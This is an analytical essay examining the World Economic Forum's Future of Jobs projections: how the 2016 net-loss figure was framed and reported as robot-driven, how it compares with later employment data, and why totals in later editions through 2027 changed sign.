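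The World Economic Forum reported that companies whose leaders made workforce planning a priority were nearly 50% more likely to plan retraining, by 61% to 39%. Those figures cannot be the percentage of each group that planned retraining, because the overall figure of 65% would have to lie between them. They add up to 100%, so they may instead be each group's share of the companies that planned retraining. In that case, they don't show that the first group was more likely to plan it, since just over two thirds of all respondents said their leaders made planning a priority.

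Companies' plans also didn't match what they said they would need. Demand was growing most for cognitive abilities, which the Forum said take much longer to develop than other skills and depend on good schooling from an early age. Companies could more easily teach skills such as managing people or operating equipment.

The Forum worried most about office and factory workers, who might lose their jobs without retraining. The disruption that threatened those jobs also gave employers less reason to pay for retraining. Only 53% of the human resources chiefs were confident in their company's strategy, and 51% of respondents, who also supplied the report's forecasts, named a poor understanding of the coming changes as one of the main obstacles.

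The 65% figure is the share of companies that intended to retrain workers, not a measure of how many workers they would reach or how much they would spend. In *Emerging and declining skills*, part of the World Economic Forum's 2020 edition of the report, employers said they offered retraining to 62% of their workforce on average, but only 42% of employees took it up. If that means 42% of those offered retraining, about a quarter of the workforce took part.

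## How was the projection reported, and did it come true?

The World Economic Forum attributed the projected net loss of 5.1 million jobs to "disruptive labour market changes", a phrase broad enough to cover all 18 drivers of change. Before the Davos meeting began, several news outlets had reported the projection as a forecast about robots.

### How the causes narrowed

The headline of the World Economic Forum's press release tied five million jobs to the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which its opening sentence defined by technologies such as AI, robotics and 3D printing. But the first bullet point added "other socio-economic and demographic changes", and further down the Forum called geopolitical volatility the biggest threat to jobs "by far". The World Economic Forum's *5 million jobs to be lost by 2020* (2016), a short article for its own website, named only technologies as the forces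 changing the workforce. The photograph at the top showed a humanoid robot's hand operating a switchboard.

Reuters stayed fairly close to the report. Hirschler (2016), in *Robots, new working ways to cost 5 mn jobs by 2020*, kept the phrase about disruptive changes and reported job gains as well as losses, though he singled out robots and AI as examples. But he attributed the fall in office jobs to smart machines taking over routine tasks, an explanation that the survey answers only partly support. He also repeated the press release's weak claim about healthcare and gave telemedicine as the reason.

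Hirschler reported the figure alongside an International Labour Organization (ILO) forecast of 11 million more unemployed people by 2020, and called the Forum's losses "additional". The Forum's report had combined the two in much the same way. Neither Hirschler nor the Forum showed that the two figures were separate, and some lost jobs could be counted in both.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle went further. Its article *Industry 4.0 to kill jobs* (2016) opened with a picture of a robot wagging its finger and said that electronics and robotics were taking over most of the work in many forward-looking companies. The survey did not find this. Few employers named robotics as a top trend, and those who did expected it to add jobs. "Industry 4.0" was also an odd label for losses that fell mostly on offices, not factories.

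Fortune published two articles about the projection on 19 January. Zaleski (2016), in *Will Robots Steal Your Job?*, attributed all the losses and gains to technological change. He described the research as a survey of 1.9 billion workers, but that number was roughly the entire workforce of the 15 economies. He quoted the head of an American robotics trade group, who said that robots were creating jobs, but didn't mention that the employers who cited robotics had also expected it to create jobs. Zillman (2016), in *For Women, The Future of Work Is Looking Bleak*, kept the Forum's wording about the cause but applied the 7.1 million to the whole global economy.

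McGregor's Washington Post column *Technology to claim 5m jobs by 2020*, which Bermuda's Royal Gazette reprinted, also focused on women. She explained clearly how an almost even split of the losses between men and women could still widen the gender gap, and she mentioned the good prospects for managers. She mistakenly applied office work's two-thirds share to the 5 million net loss instead of the 7.1 million jobs lost. More importantly, she presented the report as research on the effects of technology, next to an Oxford estimate that robots could take 47% of American jobs within two decades.

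The clearest distortion was in IBTimes UK's *Davos 2016* (2016), which said that more than five million people would lose their jobs to robots. This misstates the cause and confuses a net change in jobs with the number of people dismissed.

Workplace Insight's *Fourth industrial revolution will result in five million job losses by 2020* (2016) gave a better account of the causes, listing flexible working first. The list is still a little misleading, because employers linked flexible working, robotics and Big Data to rising employment overall and to falling employment only in certain job families. Hirschler, DW, Zaleski and McGregor all left out geopolitical volatility.

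HFS Research, an analyst firm that follows the automation business, made much the same complaint at the time in its *Davos Report*. It observed that almost all mainstream headlines had reported the figure as jobs lost to "robots", although the Forum expected AI to have only a modest effect by 2020. HFS blamed a polarised debate, but the Forum deserves some of the blame too, since it had chosen the headline and the picture of the robot hand.

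The World Economic Forum later used the phrase "robot revolution" itself. *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) said this revolution would still create 58 million net new jobs. The phrase appeared again in the 2020 press release, which the New Zealand news site Scoop carried.

### Criticism and use of the number

HFS criticised the headlines rather than the calculation, and recommended the report as a reference for debate. When the second edition came out, Oram (2018) raised a more basic objection in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, that the Forum had studied only a narrow part of the workforce. The objection applies at least as much to the 2016 total, which left out more than half of the workers in the Forum's own workforce chart.

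Campaigners started using the findings within days. Iversen (2016), writing from Davos for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, cited the report in an argument for educating girls and preventing child marriage and teenage pregnancy. She called the Fourth Industrial Revolution a "robot" revolution and warned of a setback for women "in the decades to come". The case for educating girls hardly depends on the survey, which was weak evidence for a claim about girls still at school because it stopped at 2020 and covered mostly very large employers.

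### What would count as a test?

The Forum's wording can be read in two ways. On the first reading, certain trends would destroy 5.1 million more jobs than they created. Total employment could still rise by 50 million for other reasons without refuting that. This claim is nearly impossible to test, because nobody can observe the same economies without those trends.

The second is an ordinary forecast of how many people would work in each job family. This is closer to what the survey measured, since employers reported the change in employment they expected for each occupation. Official statistics can test the forecast, at least roughly. The best parts to test are the predictions for office work and computing and the list of countries that would gain or lose jobs. The worldwide total is less suitable because it left out so many workers.

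A fair comparison should also stop before the pandemic. The ILO estimated in January 2021 that 114 million fewer people were in work in 2020 than in 2019. That figure is worldwide, but it is more than 20 times the Forum's projected net loss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted an average of about 142 million non-farm payroll jobs in 2015, 151 million in 2019 and 142 million in 2020. Comparing only 2015 with 2020 would miss both the growth before the pandemic and the losses during it.

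### What happened to jobs

The country forecasts did badly. The Forum expected net losses in Germany and Japan, but official figures show that employment rose in both countries between 2015 and 2019, from about 43 million to 45 million in Germany and from about 64 million to 67 million in Japan. Some of that growth was in healthcare and other work that the Forum could not project, so the increase doesn't rule out losses in the 12 job families. But in its press release, the Forum predicted a net loss of jobs in those countries without limiting the claim to those families. Employment growth in the United States fits the Forum's country ranking but not the worldwide rates, which imply a net loss of US jobs.

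The occupational forecasts did better, although the American figures are easy to misread. The Bureau's occupational survey shows office and administrative employment falling from 21.8 million in May 2018 to 19.5 million in May 2019, but most of that drop occurred because the Bureau was introducing a new classification, which moved about 2 million stock clerks from the office group to the transport group.

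The years 2015 to 2018 are therefore a safer comparison:

| US job group | May 2015 | May 2018 | Change | Forum's rate as a five-year total | Forum's rate as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 21.8 million | 21.8 million | about 0% | −3% | −14% |
| Computer and mathematical | 4.0 million | 4.4 million | about +9% | +2% | +10% |

The last two columns apply the Forum's worldwide rates to these three years under the two possible readings of "compound growth rate". Office work did better than even the milder forecast, while computing grew almost as fast as the stronger one. The Forum was right that computing would do much better than office work, and office work shrank as a share of American jobs because total employment grew. But the large fall in the number of office jobs, which accounted for most of the projected 5.1 million, had not appeared in the United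 States by 2018.

The United States is only one country, and the worldwide rates may have fit others better. The Bureau's survey also combines three years of responses, so it is slow to show change. But if the annual reading were correct, about 3 million American office jobs should have disappeared in three years, and even a slow survey would have shown much of that loss.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) says that the Forum ran a second survey partly to reassess its 2016 findings. A second set of expectations cannot show whether the first was right, but the report also included LinkedIn data on actual hiring between 2013 and 2017. LinkedIn's analysts fitted a trend line to each occupation's monthly share of hires. In all eight industry groups and all eight world regions, administrative assistants were among the ten fastest-declining roles and software engineers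 were among the ten fastest-growing.

That supports the contrast between office work and computing. The data fit less well with the Forum's forecast of strong growth in architecture and engineering. Mechanical and electrical engineers' share of hiring fell in the energy industry and in East Asia and the Pacific, and architects' share fell in professional services. However, an occupation's share of hiring can fall while its number of jobs grows. LinkedIn also covers many more professionals than factory workers, and the trends began two years before the Forum's forecast period.

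### Why the later totals changed sign

The Forum has published five more editions, and its net total has changed sign three times:

| Edition | Period | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change | Approximate jobs covered | Net change as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 2 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million | 516 million | −1% |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million | 1.15 billion | +5% |
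| 2020 | to 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million | – | – |
| 2023 | to 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million | 0.66 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | to 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million | 1.2 billion | +6.5% |
| 2027 | 2027–2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million | 1.5 billion | +6% |

The 2020 totals come from Scoop's *Recession and automation changes our future of work* (2020), and the 2023 totals from Allwork.Space's *WEF expects 23% of jobs will change by 2027* (2024). For the 2016 edition, the number of jobs covered is the total in the 12 projected job families. For later editions, it is an estimate. In 2025, for example, the World Economic Forum equated 170 million new jobs with 14% of employment, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion jobs.

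The projected total changed from a loss of jobs to a gain in 2018. The World Economic Forum attributed the shift to businesses' much greater understanding of the opportunities that technology offered. This may be right, but the change of method could have produced the shift on its own.

In 2016, the World Economic Forum multiplied expected growth rates by official counts of workers, which gave heavy weight to the 97 million office workers. In 2018, it asked each company what share of its workforce was in growing, stable and declining roles, and what it expected those shares to be in 2022. The 313 companies that replied had 15 million employees, and their answers implied 1.74 million new jobs and 0.98 million lost. The Forum then scaled up these figures using ILO data on non-agricultural employment and estimates of how many people work for large firms, in effect multiplying both by about 76.

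With this method, the total depends on how companies see their own workforces. Most industry groups were also optimistic about theirs in 2016, so the Forum might well have announced a net gain then if it had scaled up those answers. The group of countries had also changed, with Russia, South Korea and Switzerland among the additions and Italy, Turkey and the Gulf states dropping out.

One of the Forum's arguments for the brighter outlook in 2018 doesn't work. Companies expected emerging roles to grow from 16% to 27% of their workforce and declining roles to shrink from 31% to 21%, and the Forum concluded from this that new jobs would fully offset the losses. But shares of a workforce always add up to 100%, so when one share falls another has to rise, even if the company is dismissing half its staff. The estimate of 1.74 million jobs gained and 0.98 million lost is better evidence, although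 the Forum didn't explain how it got those numbers from the shares. A fall of ten percentage points in a workforce of 15 million would be 1.5 million lost jobs, not 0.98 million. Perhaps the Forum gave larger companies more weight in one calculation than in the other.

The 2018 report was more cautious than its publicity. The figures of 75 million and 133 million were one result from a range of estimates, and the Forum advised readers to treat them with caution. The report applied them to large firms worldwide, while the press release applied them to 20 economies. The survey did not cover small firms or informal work. Although the headline figure was 58 million new jobs, almost half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce by 2022.

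The Forum's 2023 edition returned to projecting a net loss, and linked job losses mainly to slower economic growth, supply shortages and the rising cost of living. The net figure is the difference between two much larger numbers, the jobs created and the jobs lost, so a modest change in either can reverse it. If employers had expected a fifth more new jobs, the projected loss would have disappeared.

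The projected number of new jobs rose from 69 million in the 2023 edition to 170 million in the 2025 edition, but the number of jobs covered also nearly doubled. Adjusting for that difference removes over half of the increase. Expectations did improve somewhat, as projected job losses fell from about 13% of the jobs covered to 8%. Total disruption, meaning jobs created plus jobs displaced, hardly changed, going from 23% to 22%.

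So the six totals don't form a consistent series. A rise from one edition to the next can reflect a wider base, a different set of countries or a new question as easily as a change in employers' expectations. The totals also can't be added together, because their periods overlap.

### Clerical work in the newest edition

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, covers more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies, a much larger sample than the first edition's. Kitson (2026), in *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032*, put the expected net job growth at 6%. Kitson's headline and Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) both contrast the gain with AI, although the Forum lists technology as one of five major trends, alongside geopolitics, the economy, demographic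 change, and climate and energy.

Clerical jobs are still expected to decline, even though the projected total has improved. Human Resources Online's *The fastest-declining job roles by 2032* (2026) lists cashiers, bank tellers and administrative assistants. Employers in India expect the largest losses among data entry clerks and administrative assistants, according to The New Indian Express' *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (2026). The 2018 edition had a similar list, with data entry clerks, payroll clerks and secretaries near the top. The Forum has been much more consistent about which jobs will decline than about whether the total number of jobs will rise or fall.

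Customer service is an exception. In 2016, it was the World Economic Forum's main example of office work that technology would make obsolete. In 2018, the Forum listed customer service workers among both the growing and the declining roles, because employers in different industries disagreed.
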